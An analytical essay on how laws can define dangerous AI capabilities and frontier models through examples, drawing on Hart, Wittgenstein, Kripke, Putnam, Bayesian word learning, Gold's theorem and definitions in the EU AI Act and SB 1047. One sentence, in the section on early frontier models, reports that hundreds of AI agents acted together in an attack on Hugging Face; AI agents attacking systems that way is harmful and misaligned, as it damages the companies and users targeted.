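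More examples would rule out more readings. If the legislator adds that the model with the expert is dangerous too, working unaided and working fast can't be requirements, and 7 readings remain. If the legislator also says that writing attacks from published flaws doesn't count, finding unknown flaws must be a requirement, which leaves 4. But those 4 readings still split evenly on whether the model that finds flaws without exploiting them is covered, and they split evenly on the tennis club too.

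These figures also make the method look better than it is, because they count only readings that are plain lists of requirements. "Any three of the five" is a sensible reading that isn't among the 31, and it would cover all four later models in the table.

### Hats in church and vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long experience of guiding people by example, because courts treat earlier decisions as precedents. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compares two fathers on the way to church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take his hat off when he goes in. The other takes off his own hat and says that this is the right way to behave.

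The second boy has to guess which details of his father's example matter. He may wonder whether he must use his right hand, take the hat off slowly or put it under the seat, and whether he may put it back on once he is inside. He guesses well because he has common sense, knows roughly what adults think important and understands what sort of occasion going to church is, but the example itself supplies none of this. The first boy seems much better off, because his father has told him in words which feature matters.

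Hart says that legal thinkers of his century gradually came to see that general rules have much less of an advantage over examples than it seems, though they sometimes exaggerated the point. General words have unclear cases too. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars and buses, but there are reasons on both sides about whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. An official can then only ask whether the toy car is enough like an ordinary car in the ways that matter. The words of the rule do little more than mark out a standard example, so the official is again reasoning from an example. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of a rule "open texture", and he thinks every general rule has it.

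People who make rules don't know every case that will come up, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they haven't imagined. When the town banned cars, it chose quiet over driving, but nobody considered whether to choose quiet over children's toys. When the toy car arrives, somebody has to decide, and the decision settles a little more of what "vehicle" means in this rule. In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert traces this idea to the philosophers Wittgenstein and Friedrich Waismann and finds it very similar to prototype theory in psychology. According to that theory, people sort things by how closely they resemble a typical member of a category, which is why a robin seems more obviously a bird than a penguin does.

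A legislator could try to remove uncertainty about borderline cases by writing all five features of the browser hack into the statute and requiring every one. None of the four later models in the table would then count. That includes the model that works with an expert for three weeks, whether or not anyone would want it exempt once it existed. Hart warns against this way of making rules, which treats the features of the plain case as necessary and sufficient. He says it decides future questions in advance "but also in the dark".

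Examples and descriptions both leave something open, so the argument does not show that examples are useless or that descriptions are free of problems. An example leaves open which features matter, while a description specifies the features but leaves open what counts as having them. If a statute covers "widely used" programs, a court may struggle with a program that has 40,000 users, but both sides know they are arguing about how widely it is used. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and "long-range autonomy" was of this kind. Nobody doubted that autonomy was relevant, but there was disagreement about whether the wording made it a condition and whether the model had enough of it.

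Hart also argues that firm rules work when one fact outweighs nearly everything else about an event. The law can forbid killing because a death matters that much and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few. Stopping and looking before a crossing is usually good practice but may be wrong for a driver with a bleeding passenger, so the law asks for "reasonable care" and courts decide what that requires. Finding software flaws looks much more like this second case, because the same act can be a service or a crime depending on whether a defender or a thief does it. For such matters, Hart describes legislatures setting a general standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" in an industry, and leaving the details to an expert body. That body can publish its rules before anyone faces a penalty for breaking them.

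### Adding a word that sorts

Wittgenstein says that pointing explains a word when the word's general role is already clear. If I know that somebody is explaining a colour word, "That is called 'sepia'" will help me understand it. Similarly, someone who is shown the king in chess learns how to use the piece if they already know the rules and only need to learn its shape, but they learn very little if they have never seen a board game.

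One remedy is to add a word for the kind of thing being defined. "This number is called 'two'" leaves less room for error than "This is called 'two'". Wittgenstein raises the worry that we would then have to explain "number", and the words we used to explain it, and so on, but he isn't much troubled by it. Whether a listener needs the extra word depends on the listener and the circumstances, and he points out that people can misunderstand any definition, including one in general terms. In effect, he holds that a definition only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would actually happen, not every possible one.

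This seems right, and it explains why ostensive definitions work so well in ordinary life. For drafters, "this *rate of finding unknown flaws* is dangerous" is much better than "this is dangerous", because it rules out nearly all of the 31 readings. But most of the definition then comes from the sorting word. A legislator who can supply that word has already decided which features matter, and the example only shows how much of them is too much.

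The word "capability" is too broad to show which feature of the example is dangerous, since finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, working unaided and working fast are all capabilities or ways of having one. It does rule out some misreadings, such as that the danger lay in the browser's poor security.

Wittgenstein's learner and Hart's boy also both want to understand what is meant. A company that would lose money if its model counted as dangerous has good reason to look for the narrowest reading it can defend, and it can pay lawyers to find one. A watchdog group may look just as hard for the broadest. Wittgenstein's test was whether the listener takes the definition differently from how the speaker wishes, and a definition that students take as intended may well be read differently in court.

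### Gold, water and hidden natures

A more ambitious reply is that the speaker doesn't need to know which features matter, because the nature of the examples determines this and people can discover it later. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from 1970, argues that words for natural kinds (gold, water, tigers) work like this. People first identified gold as a yellow metal. But iron pyrites ("fool's gold") looks much like gold and isn't gold. And if gold's yellowness turned out to be an optical illusion, we would conclude that gold isn't yellow, not that gold doesn't exist. So the look is neither enough to make something gold nor strictly needed. Whether something is gold depends on whether it is the same stuff as the samples, which scientists found to be the element with atomic number 79.

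Kripke says the same of animals. If explorers found creatures that looked exactly like tigers but turned out to be reptiles, they wouldn't be tigers. He thinks the word "tiger" already excluded such creatures before anyone had looked inside a tiger. Likewise, a cat is whatever belongs to a certain kind, and "the kind can be identified by paradigmatic instances". Speakers can use such a word correctly for centuries without being able to state what something must be for the word to apply to it.

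Hilary Putnam (1973) makes the point with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that its lakes and oceans hold a liquid with a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would assume that the word meant the same in both places until they analysed the liquid. Putnam also considers two people in 1750, one on each planet, in the same state of mind. Neither knew any modern chemistry, and their scientists would need about fifty more years to discover the difference. Putnam holds that their words still applied to different liquids, because each had learned the word from samples of a different liquid.

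If this is correct, it directly answers the counting argument. A set of samples belongs to indefinitely many classes, but perhaps only one of these is a real kind, and "the same kind as this" picks it out without anyone having to describe it. A legislator could point to the model that hacked the browser, say "anything of that kind", and leave researchers to find out later what the kind was. According to *Notes on Kripke "Naming and Necessity," Lecture 3, Part 2 of 2* (2024), a reader's commentary, Kripke allows newly discovered items to be added to the original sample, so later incidents could join the first one and improve everyone's understanding of the kind.

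The theory assumes that the examples belong to a single kind. Kripke admits that we only suppose this about tigers in advance, based on past experience with animals that look alike, live together and mate. The animals we call tigers could turn out to be two unrelated kinds. Something like this happened with jade, a word carvers and buyers used for what turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. No fact about the samples showed which of the two was "really" jade. People went on using the word for both, but they could equally well have kept it for one.

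A sample can also belong to several real kinds at once. A tiger is also a big cat, a mammal and a vertebrate, and biologists recognize all of these groups. "The same kind as this" might therefore cover only tigers, or lions and whales as well. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because somebody has to say whether the animal is a sample *as* a tiger or *as* a mammal. Appealing to a hidden nature doesn't settle this, because each of the groups has one.

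Kripke and Putnam both supply the missing sorting word. Kripke writes that we can say in advance that we use "tiger" to designate a species. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam says that pointing to a glass and calling its contents "water" presupposes a certain "sameness relation", such as being the same *liquid*. Had he said "the same drink", the definition might have covered lemonade. The sample theory therefore needs a sorting word just as Wittgenstein's pointing did, but the word can be less informative. People in 1750 could use "liquid" to fix what "water" referred to, even though the word gave them no information about hydrogen or oxygen and they couldn't have stated the condition for being water.

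### Whether danger has a hidden nature

For dangerous capabilities, the sorting word would have to be something like "the same ability", and some underlying fact, perhaps about how the network works inside, would have to make two abilities the same. Such a fact may exist. One candidate would be a general ability behind most benchmark scores, if there turned out to be one. But that general ability would be a poor guide to danger, since harmless models would have plenty of it too.

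A second model might break into browsers as well as the first one did, but by an entirely different internal process. The sample theory might then say that the second model isn't hacking, just as fool's gold isn't gold. Nobody would accept that as a reason to leave it out of the law. A counterfeit gold coin is worthless to a buyer who wants gold, but a successful attack does its damage whatever process produced it. "Hacking" is therefore more like "corkscrew", which applies to anything that pulls corks, than like "gold". The sample theory was never meant for words defined by function, and it gives the wrong answer for them.

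The word "dangerous" raises a further problem, because danger depends on much besides the model. Two identical copies of the model that attacked the browser would not be equally dangerous if one were in a country where every browser updates itself within the hour and the other were in a country where most people run versions that are years old. They would also differ in danger within the same country if one were on a locked server that only ten researchers could use and anyone could download the other. In both cases the copies have the same inner nature and only their surroundings differ. This reverses the Twin Earth case, in which the surroundings looked alike but the substance was different.

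"Weed" is a similar word. Botanists have no account of the inner nature of weeds, because a weed is any plant that grows where a gardener doesn't want it. Poppies are weeds in a wheat field but not in a flower bed. A few examples can still teach a new gardener the word, but only if he also learns what the garden is for, which he can't learn by studying the plants.

A defender of the sample theory could use the samples to define "capability" alone. The law would then name certain abilities, and an official would decide separately when each one was dangerous, taking defences and access into account. This division is sensible, but it still needs a condition for when an ability becomes dangerous, and the samples can't supply one.

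The theory is more promising for things that do have a traceable nature. A rule about a virus can point to a stored sample and cover anything of the same species, including strains nobody has sequenced. A rule against spreading a stolen model might point to the original and cover whatever descends from it, much as we classify animals by descent. A model's lineage is a matter of fact, even when outsiders find it hard to prove. Neither rule defines danger, though, because whoever wrote it would already have decided that the virus or model was dangerous.

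When chemists learned more about gold, they found out which of the old lumps had been gold all along. A regulator that adds a new incident to its examples of dangerous capability may be making a similar discovery, but it may also be deciding what the term will cover, as Hart's official does with the toy car. A company that released a similar model the month before could reasonably ask whether its model already counted as dangerous or whether the regulator has only now decided that it does.

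### Family resemblance

All of these replies assume that the examples have something in common, known or unknown. Wittgenstein questions that too. He asks what is common to everything we call a game, and tells the reader to look before answering. Board games and card games share many features, but not all. Many games have winners and losers, but patience has only one player, and a child throwing a ball against a wall isn't competing with anybody. Chess and tennis take very different skills, and ring-a-ring-a-roses is fun but has little else in common with either. Games are connected by overlapping similarities, which he compares to the build, features and gait that family members share, and no single feature has to be present in all of them.

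On this view, we can define a term by example even if the things it covers share no common feature. Wittgenstein says we would explain the word "game" by giving examples and adding "This and similar things are called 'games'", and he denies that we are withholding a better definition. The capabilities on common lists of dangerous capabilities seem to be related in a similar way. Hacking and designing weapons both take technical skill, deception and persuasion both work on people's beliefs, and a hacker often has to deceive. Persuasion and designing weapons have less in common.

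This is a convincing account of how we use such words, but it has a serious weakness as a way of deciding cases, because a chain of similar things can end in something quite unlike the first. Suppose one thing has features 1, 2 and 3, the next has 2, 3 and 4, the third has 3, 4 and 5, and the last has 4, 5 and 6. Each shares two features with its neighbour, but the first and last share none. If sharing two features with any existing member were enough to qualify, all four would belong. In software, a definition could be extended from a model that exploits unknown flaws to one that only finds them, then to one that finds ordinary bugs, and then to one that suggests tidier code. Each step is small, but the definition could end up covering a programmer's spelling checker. A regulator who extended a definition one plausible comparison at a time would produce the creep that Anderljung and colleagues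 feared.

A definition's purpose can limit how far it extends beyond its examples. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The other person says he didn't mean that sort of game. He need not have thought of dice when he made the request for his complaint to be justified, because we know what people usually want for children. A legislator could make the same complaint about a model that did something nobody had foreseen, and could be right. But a company may be fined for the misunderstanding, not just mildly rebuked.

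Wittgenstein says that we don't know the boundary of "game" because nobody has drawn one, and that we are free to draw one "for a special purpose". People measured length in paces perfectly well long before anyone fixed the pace at 75 centimetres. They could still pace out a garden without that figure, but a court that had to fine somebody for planting a hedge within ten paces of the road would need it.

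## Examples that share incidental features

Examples mislead people most easily when they are too much alike. Suppose a visitor to England asks what a pub is, and a friend shows him three in the same village, all with thatched roofs. The visitor may think a pub must have thatch and fail to recognize one with a tiled roof. Thatch is an incidental feature, because all the examples share it but it isn't what makes them pubs. A legislator who explains "frontier model" by naming a few famous models risks misleading readers in the same way, because famous models tend to come from similar companies that used similar methods at about the same time.

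Counting the classes that fit a set of examples treats every class as equally likely. Most readers find some classes much more plausible than others, and they can use probability theory to work out how much a few examples should change their minds.

### Weighing the readings

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, consider a child who hears the word "dog" when a Dalmatian called Max runs past. The word could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all animals or only Max. In their theory, the learner scores each candidate class by multiplying its prior, which is how plausible the class was as a meaning before the learner saw any examples, by its likelihood, which is how probable the examples would be if the word meant that class. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives the probability of that class.

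Xu and Tenenbaum calculate the likelihood by assuming that each example is a random draw from the class. If a class h has |h| members, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|, and the chance of drawing n particular ones in a row is (1/|h|)^n, if the same member can be drawn more than once. If any of the examples lies outside h, the likelihood is zero. When a small class and a large class both contain all the examples, the small one makes them more probable, and its advantage multiplies with each new example. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

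In an invented case, 40 models have some dangerous ability D, and a law is meant to cover all 40. Twenty of them are large chat models, and no other large chat models exist. A reader considers only two meanings and, because the law is about D, starts with a probability of 0.8 for the intended one, "models able to do D", and 0.2 for the narrower one, "large chat models". The law then gives three examples, all large chat models.

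The narrow class scores 0.2 × (1/20)^3 = 0.000025, and the intended class scores 0.8 × (1/40)^3 = 0.0000125. The narrow class now has twice the score of the intended one, so its probability is 2/3.

| Examples so far, all large chat models | "Large chat models" | "Models able to do D" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

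These examples are all consistent with the intended meaning. But if the law meant all 40 models, three picked at random would all be large chat models only one time in eight, so the reader suspects that it means only large chat models. Adding more examples of the same kind makes the misunderstanding worse.

To judge whether the law covers a new model, the reader adds up the probabilities of all the classes that contain it. For a small specialised model that can do D, the total was 0.8 before he saw the examples and is 1/3 afterwards. But if the law gives one such model as a fourth example, the narrow class has a likelihood of zero, and the reader can be certain that the law means the broad one. Typical examples could not make him certain of either class, however many the law gave.

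The result also depends heavily on the reader's initial probability for the narrow class. After three examples, a reader who started at 0.05 would reach only 0.30, while one who started at 0.5 would reach 0.89. A watchdog group and a company's lawyer could therefore both reason correctly from the same three examples and still disagree.

But learners need priors to generalise from examples. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave every possible class the same prior would always favour the class containing only the examples. If only ten models existed, three examples would have a likelihood of 1/27 under the class of just those three and 1/1000 under the class of all ten. People generalise only because they dismiss most classes in advance, including any built on words like Goodman's "grue".

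### Dalmatians and famous models

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason like this. They showed 22 students photographs of things that a word in a puppet's language applied to, and asked them to pick out other things it applied to from 24 more photographs. After a single example, such as one Dalmatian, the students chose 76% of the items in the next broader category, such as other breeds of dog. After three nearly identical examples, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16%. When the three examples varied (a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt), they chose 91%.

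The fall from 76% to 16% should worry a drafter most. Seeing two more Dalmatians led most of the students to conclude that the word didn't mean "dog", even though the extra examples were consistent with that meaning.

In another of their experiments, four-year-olds narrowed a word's meaning after seeing three similar objects, but not after an adult named the same object three times. The children were right, because repeating an example gives no new information about how far a category extends. Similarly, a law that names three releases of one product as examples may define its category little better than a law that names only one.

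The arithmetic assumes random draws, but legislators probably name the most famous models. In the invented case, suppose that the three most famous models able to do D are also the three most famous large chat models. The drafter would then have named the same three whichever class he had in mind. The examples have a likelihood of one under either class, so the priors stay at 0.2 and 0.8. The reader learns that the law covers these three models, but learns nothing about which class they represent. A small specialised model among the examples would still rule out the narrow class, however the drafter chose it, because it can't belong to that class.

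If the drafter chooses examples because they are well known, but the reader takes them as typical, the reader will give the narrow class a probability of 2/3 when he should have left it at 0.2. He might go even higher if he thinks the drafter chose the examples to teach, since he may reason that a helpful teacher who meant to include small models would have named one. A company that makes small models would have an incentive to accept this reasoning.

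People seem to notice how somebody chose the examples, though not very reliably. In another paper, Xu and Tenenbaum reported that people generalised more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher presented an example than when it came from a source without that knowledge. Lewis and Frank repeated this work in five experiments and found the same effect, but smaller. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when he made random sampling explicit, but still not consistently. So the calculation describes what a careful reader should infer better than it predicts what a judge will infer. The experiments with Mr. Frog also used animals, vegetables and vehicles, which people already know how to sort, while readers have much weaker habits for sorting AI models.

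### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical result about learning a category from positive examples alone, meaning examples of what belongs to the category and none of what doesn't. The result depends on specific conditions, and a reader who overlooks them could easily mistake it for a proof that examples never define anything. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) describes a long series of scholars who misread it.

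- A language is any set of finite strings of symbols from one fixed, finite alphabet.
- The learner receives an endless sequence of strings from the target language. Every string in the language appears at least once, in any order and with repeats allowed, and no string from outside the language ever appears.
- After each string, the learner makes a guess, in the form of a program that lists the strings of a language. The learner can be any computable procedure that turns the strings seen so far into a guess.
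- The learner succeeds on a language if, whatever the order of the strings, there comes a point after which the guess is right and never changes.

Gold proved that no learner succeeds on every language in a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, even when the sequences of examples are limited to those a computer could generate. Johnson gives a simpler version that holds for any learner, computable or not, and requires only an infinite series of sets, each containing the one before, and their union.

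The proof shows that any learning method fails on at least one of the candidate categories. Suppose models can be of any size and the categories are "models up to size 1", "models up to size 2" and so on without end, plus "models of any size". We show the learner models up to size 1 until he guesses "up to size 1", then add models of size 2 until he guesses "up to size 2", and so on. If he makes the expected guess at every stage, he never settles on an answer, although we are showing him a full set of examples of "models of any size". If at some stage he doesn't, perhaps because he has jumped to "any size", we never add larger models, and his guess stays wrong.

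The difficulty comes from how the candidates are related to each other, not from how complex each one is. Any single category can still be learned. Johnson points out that a learner who always guesses the same language has trivially learned that language.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a reader who is choosing from a short list of candidates. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from positive examples, a result that Alves (2021) calls a complete characterisation in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*. As Johnson states her condition, each language in the collection must contain some finite set of strings that doesn't fit inside any smaller candidate within that language. The invented case meets this condition, because a small specialised model belongs to "models able to do D" and not to "large chat models".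 A reader who always guessed the smallest class that fits would start with "large chat models" and switch to the broader class on seeing that example.

Gold's standard of success also fits a statute poorly. It puts no limit on how many examples the learner may need, whereas a law might offer three. Johnson cites an estimate that a child needs about 4.3 million sentences to learn a language. On the other hand, Gold's standard requires the learner to succeed even if someone orders the examples to be as confusing as possible, though drafters don't try to confuse their readers. The learner's guess must also be exactly right. Alves treats exact learning as only one way to measure the distance between a guess and the truth, and a drafter might well accept a guess that was nearly right.

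The theorem applies to every learner, including those with sensible biases such as a preference for simple categories. If the possible meanings of a statute's examples formed an endless series like the one in the proof, even a very clever judge could not always work out which meaning was intended. But actual disputes about a statute usually involve only a few rival readings, so in practice the greater risk is that drafters give too few examples and make them too similar.

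A positive example can never contradict a reading that is too broad. If a reader thinks the law covers every AI model, each example the law gives will fit. He may grow suspicious if all the examples are powerful models, but he can use the size principle to judge how suspicious to be only if the examples are drawn at random. An example labelled as not covered contradicts the broad reading outright. Gold also showed that learners who receive such negative examples can learn far larger collections of languages, including some that, by his theorem, cannot be learned from positive examples alone. Johnson warns against concluding that children must therefore receive such corrections, and it would be equally wrong to conclude that every statute must contain negative examples.

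### What the early frontier models had in common

Anyone listing frontier models in 2023 would have started with GPT-4 and a few rivals. Besides being very capable, these models had at least four things in common. A few well-known companies had made them, using enormous amounts of compute in pre-training. They were general models trained mostly on text, and people used them one at a time to answer requests.

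Of the features that frontier models shared, pre-training scale was the least likely to be incidental. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that researchers could roughly predict a model's performance from its training compute and data. Regulators could also see who was buying the chips and energy. Nearly every major frontier AI law or draft that Caputo examined relied on scale.

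By early 2025, companies were increasingly getting better results by letting models use more compute when they answer, a method often called reasoning. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that an early version of its reasoning model, R1, solved 71% of the problems from a hard American mathematics contest with one attempt at each, and 87% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. The model's weights and training compute were the same in both cases. GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, even though it probably took less training compute.

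Caputo wrote when reports were suggesting that gains from pre-training had begun to level off, though he noted that people disagreed about this. The argument about definitions doesn't depend on who was right, because more pre-training can keep producing better models without being what makes a model a frontier model. Most good pianists became good through years of practice, but nobody would define a good pianist as someone who has practised for 10,000 hours, because a prodigy might need fewer and some people never improve. A feature that causes things to belong to a category can still be incidental, and it is especially tempting to use in a definition because for a while it picks out nearly the right things.

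Caputo also suggests that European regulators probably relied, without saying so, on being able to watch a small group of leading companies. Whenever OpenAI made a new model, for example, officials could decide whether the law covered it. That works only while officials know which companies to watch, and he expects many more companies to produce frontier models if pre-training scale matters less.

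A model can have some of the biological abilities that worry people without being trained on general text. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. These viruses don't infect people, so the experiment wasn't an example of a dangerous capability, but designing a working virus is close to what biosecurity experts fear. Someone who had learned the category from chat models might not think of Evo, because it can't hold a conversation.

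Whether training on general text is an incidental feature depends on which category is being defined. Most people use "frontier model" for general-purpose models, so Evo's narrowness may be a good reason to leave it out. But narrow models can also have dangerous capabilities, so a drafter who uses the same famous chat models to explain both terms will probably lead readers to think that only general-purpose models can be dangerous. The US executive order of October 2023 avoided this mistake by setting a separate compute threshold, a thousandth of its main one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

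The assumption that a model works alone is also out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had acted together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Caputo had already noted that the EU's AI Act covers "models", but that "systems" and "agents" might replace them as significant sources of risk. Examples that all show one model answering one person don't help readers decide whether a group has a dangerous capability that none of its members has alone.

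It would be unfair to call the early drafters careless, because in 2023 hardly any small, specialised or collective examples were as striking as GPT-4. A feature that every known case shares doesn't look incidental, and the drafters would have needed to see a case without it to recognise that it was.

### Varied examples

The obvious remedy is to choose examples that differ in every way that is irrelevant to the definition. In the invented case, naming one small specialised model was enough to correct the reader. If a law about dangerous biological abilities named both a chat model and a DNA model, few readers would think it covered only models that can hold a conversation.

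To do this, the drafter has to know which features don't matter, and often nobody knows that yet. He also needs examples that exist. He could invent one, such as a small model with a frightening ability, but if no such model can be built, the example may lead people to misjudge which abilities matter.

Varied examples also encourage broad readings. After seeing a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig as examples, the students in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment chose 87% of the other animals. Similarly, a reader who sees a giant chat model listed beside a small DNA model may conclude that the law covers nearly everything. This would alarm small developers, whom SB 53's authors said they wanted to spare. Varied examples show that a category is at least a certain width, but don't firmly establish where it ends.

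### Near misses

A near miss is a non-member of a category that closely resembles a member. Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, used near misses around 1970 to teach a program what an arch is. He showed it an arch made of two upright toy blocks with a third across the top, then the same arrangement with the uprights touching, labelled as not an arch. The program learned from the difference that an arch needs a gap between the uprights. A picture of a duck would also have been a correct non-example, but it differs from an arch in too many ways to show which features matter.

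A harmless example rules out more readings when it differs from the dangerous one in fewer features. The imagined browser hack has five features and 31 possible readings. Suppose the drafter labels as harmless a model that matched the original except that it couldn't exploit the flaw it found. The definition must then require exploitation, which leaves 16 readings. If the harmless model had also been slow, the reader couldn't tell which difference made it harmless, and 24 readings would remain. A harmless model with none of the five features would leave all 31.

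The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models include a near miss, which shows that passing their working test isn't always enough. The test covers a model's training compute and whether it can generate language, images or video. A large model that only transcribes speech can pass both parts, but the Commission places it outside the category because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

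Near misses are hard to produce. Working out whether each of five features matters requires five cases that each differ from the original example in one feature, and more if some features matter only in combination. Real models rarely differ in just one way, so most of these cases would have to be hypothetical.

Labelling a model as outside the definition also creates a commitment. The model's maker will rely on the label, and competitors will build models as similar to it as they can. Researchers later found better ways to prompt GPT-3, and if the same happens with the labelled model and reveals a dangerous capability, the law will be describing a dangerous model as safe. The regulator can withdraw the label, but it will then have to explain the change to a company that followed the rules.

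### A reason for each example

In theory, the easiest remedy is to say why each example is included. If the drafter writes "We name this model because it exploited an unknown flaw without help", the reader knows to ignore the model's size, maker and chat window. Even an unflattering reason is useful. If the drafter admits to naming three models because everyone has heard of them, a careful reader will know not to treat their similarities as clues to what the definition covers.

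Reasons also help if an example turns out to lack the ability the drafter credited it with, because people can then drop the example and keep the reason.

People agree more easily on an example than on the reason for choosing it. Three legislators might all want to name the same model in a law, one because it can hack, another because it works without supervision, and the third because a foreign company made it. They can pass a law that only names the model, but they may lose their majority if the law must also include a reason.

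Publishing detailed reasons can also be dangerous. If a regulator explained exactly which step in making a pathogen a model had helped with, attackers would learn where a model can help them. The regulator may have to give the full reason only to the developer and a vaguer one to the public. Other companies would then have to work out from the vaguer reason whether their own models are covered.

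## Defining frontier models by comparison with today's leading models

A legislature can use a well-known model as a capability threshold without saying which of the model's features matter. The rule then covers any model that is at least as capable, regardless of who made it or how they trained it. The reference model works like the metal cylinder near Paris that defined the kilogram until 2019. A grocer could sell a kilogram of potatoes without knowing anything about the cylinder, as long as his scales were calibrated to it.

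A comparison like this needs a model to compare with, a date and a way to measure. The best-known definitions of frontier AI all leave at least one of these unclear.

### Four wordings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Their announcement defined frontier models as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model, because none can be more capable than the most capable one. A model still in training might qualify, but only until its developer finished it and it became an existing model.

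The founders presumably meant models that were better than any released before them. Some models fit this definition, but it would permanently exclude a model released the day after a slightly better one.

The British government avoided the problem a few months later, in a paper for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The best model now qualifies, because it matches itself, but it is less clear which others do. If a model has to match the very best one, the category may have only one member. If it only has to match the weakest of "today's most advanced models", the definition is circular, because applying it requires already knowing which models are the most advanced.

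Models also rank differently on different tests, so a single number can't fully describe capability. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, ran 33 models on four benchmarks for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. OpenAI's o1-preview came first on both question-answering tests, while its o3-mini came first in mathematics and programming. If a frontier model had to match the best result on every test, none of the 33 would qualify.

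The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words as the British definition. Its closest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and a model can enter that class by having "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. "Recorded" is a small improvement on the British "present", because it suggests documented test results. But the article doesn't specify whether the most advanced models are those of 2024, when the Act became law, or those available when someone applies it. The explanatory text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the Act's compute threshold over time to reflect technological change, so lawmakers probably wanted the comparison to change over time too.

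Article 51 makes the definition easier to apply by adding a compute threshold. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a company can contest the presumption by using the model's capabilities to show that the model doesn't present a systemic risk.

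A model below 10^25 operations can also fall into the class if benchmarks or other technical tools show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it. *Legal Considerations* identifies seven criteria for designation in Annex XIII of the Act, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can base a designation on a model's "impact" as well as its capabilities, so it could designate a moderately capable model because a great many people use it.

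The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text quoted in *Legal Considerations*, it also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained above that threshold in 2024. Performance was to be measured on the benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art models.

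This wording includes a date and at least a rough method of measurement, but no specific model or benchmark. Two developers could each have used 10^26 operations in 2024 and ended up with models of quite different quality. The bill didn't specify which model would set the level, or how close two performances must be to count as similar.

| Definition | What a model must do | Compared with | Does the comparison move? |
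|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | exceed | the most advanced existing models | yes |
| UK government, 2023 | match or exceed | today's most advanced models | yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(64) | match or exceed | capabilities recorded in the most advanced models | probably |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | use enough compute to be likely to perform similarly or better | a model trained with over 10^26 operations in 2024 | no |

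### Moving and fixed comparisons

A comparison with today's leading models changes whenever a better model comes out, unlike a comparison with the models of 2024. This difference matters more the longer a law is in force.

Suppose companies release three models a year and we can score capability exactly. The models score 2, 6 and 10 in year 0, then 12, 16 and 20 in year 1, and ten points higher each year after that. A model is dangerous if it scores 20 or more. One law uses a moving comparison and covers every model within five points of the current leader. Another uses a fixed comparison and covers every model that scores at least 10, the leader's score in year 0.

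| Year | Dangerous models in existence | Covered by the moving law | Dangerous models it misses | Covered by the fixed law | Harmless models it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 |

The moving law's safety rules apply to the leading model of year 1 for a year, then stop applying when better models come out, although the model can do as much damage as before. By year 3, the moving law misses five of the seven dangerous models. The fixed law covers all seven, but the total number of models it covers rises from one to ten, which would worry a legislature that had promised to regulate only a few large companies. The fixed law also covers every dangerous model only because its threshold happens to be below the score at which models become dangerous. If the threshold had been 30, the law would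 have missed three dangerous models.

There is a case for dropping older models from the definition, because society's defences may have improved or, as Anderljung and colleagues add, people may understand the risks better. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once everyone has repaired those flaws. But under a moving comparison, a model stops counting as a frontier model when a rival company brings out a better one, whether or not the flaws have been repaired. A hospital that hasn't updated its computers for three years is no safer from last year's model once the better one comes out.

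Moving comparisons also make it harder for developers to tell in advance whether the duties will apply to a model. A company planning a long training run would have to guess what its competitors will release in the meantime, whereas under a fixed comparison it would only have to predict its own model's performance. A company that expected a rival to overtake it soon could also avoid the duties by delaying its release by a few weeks.

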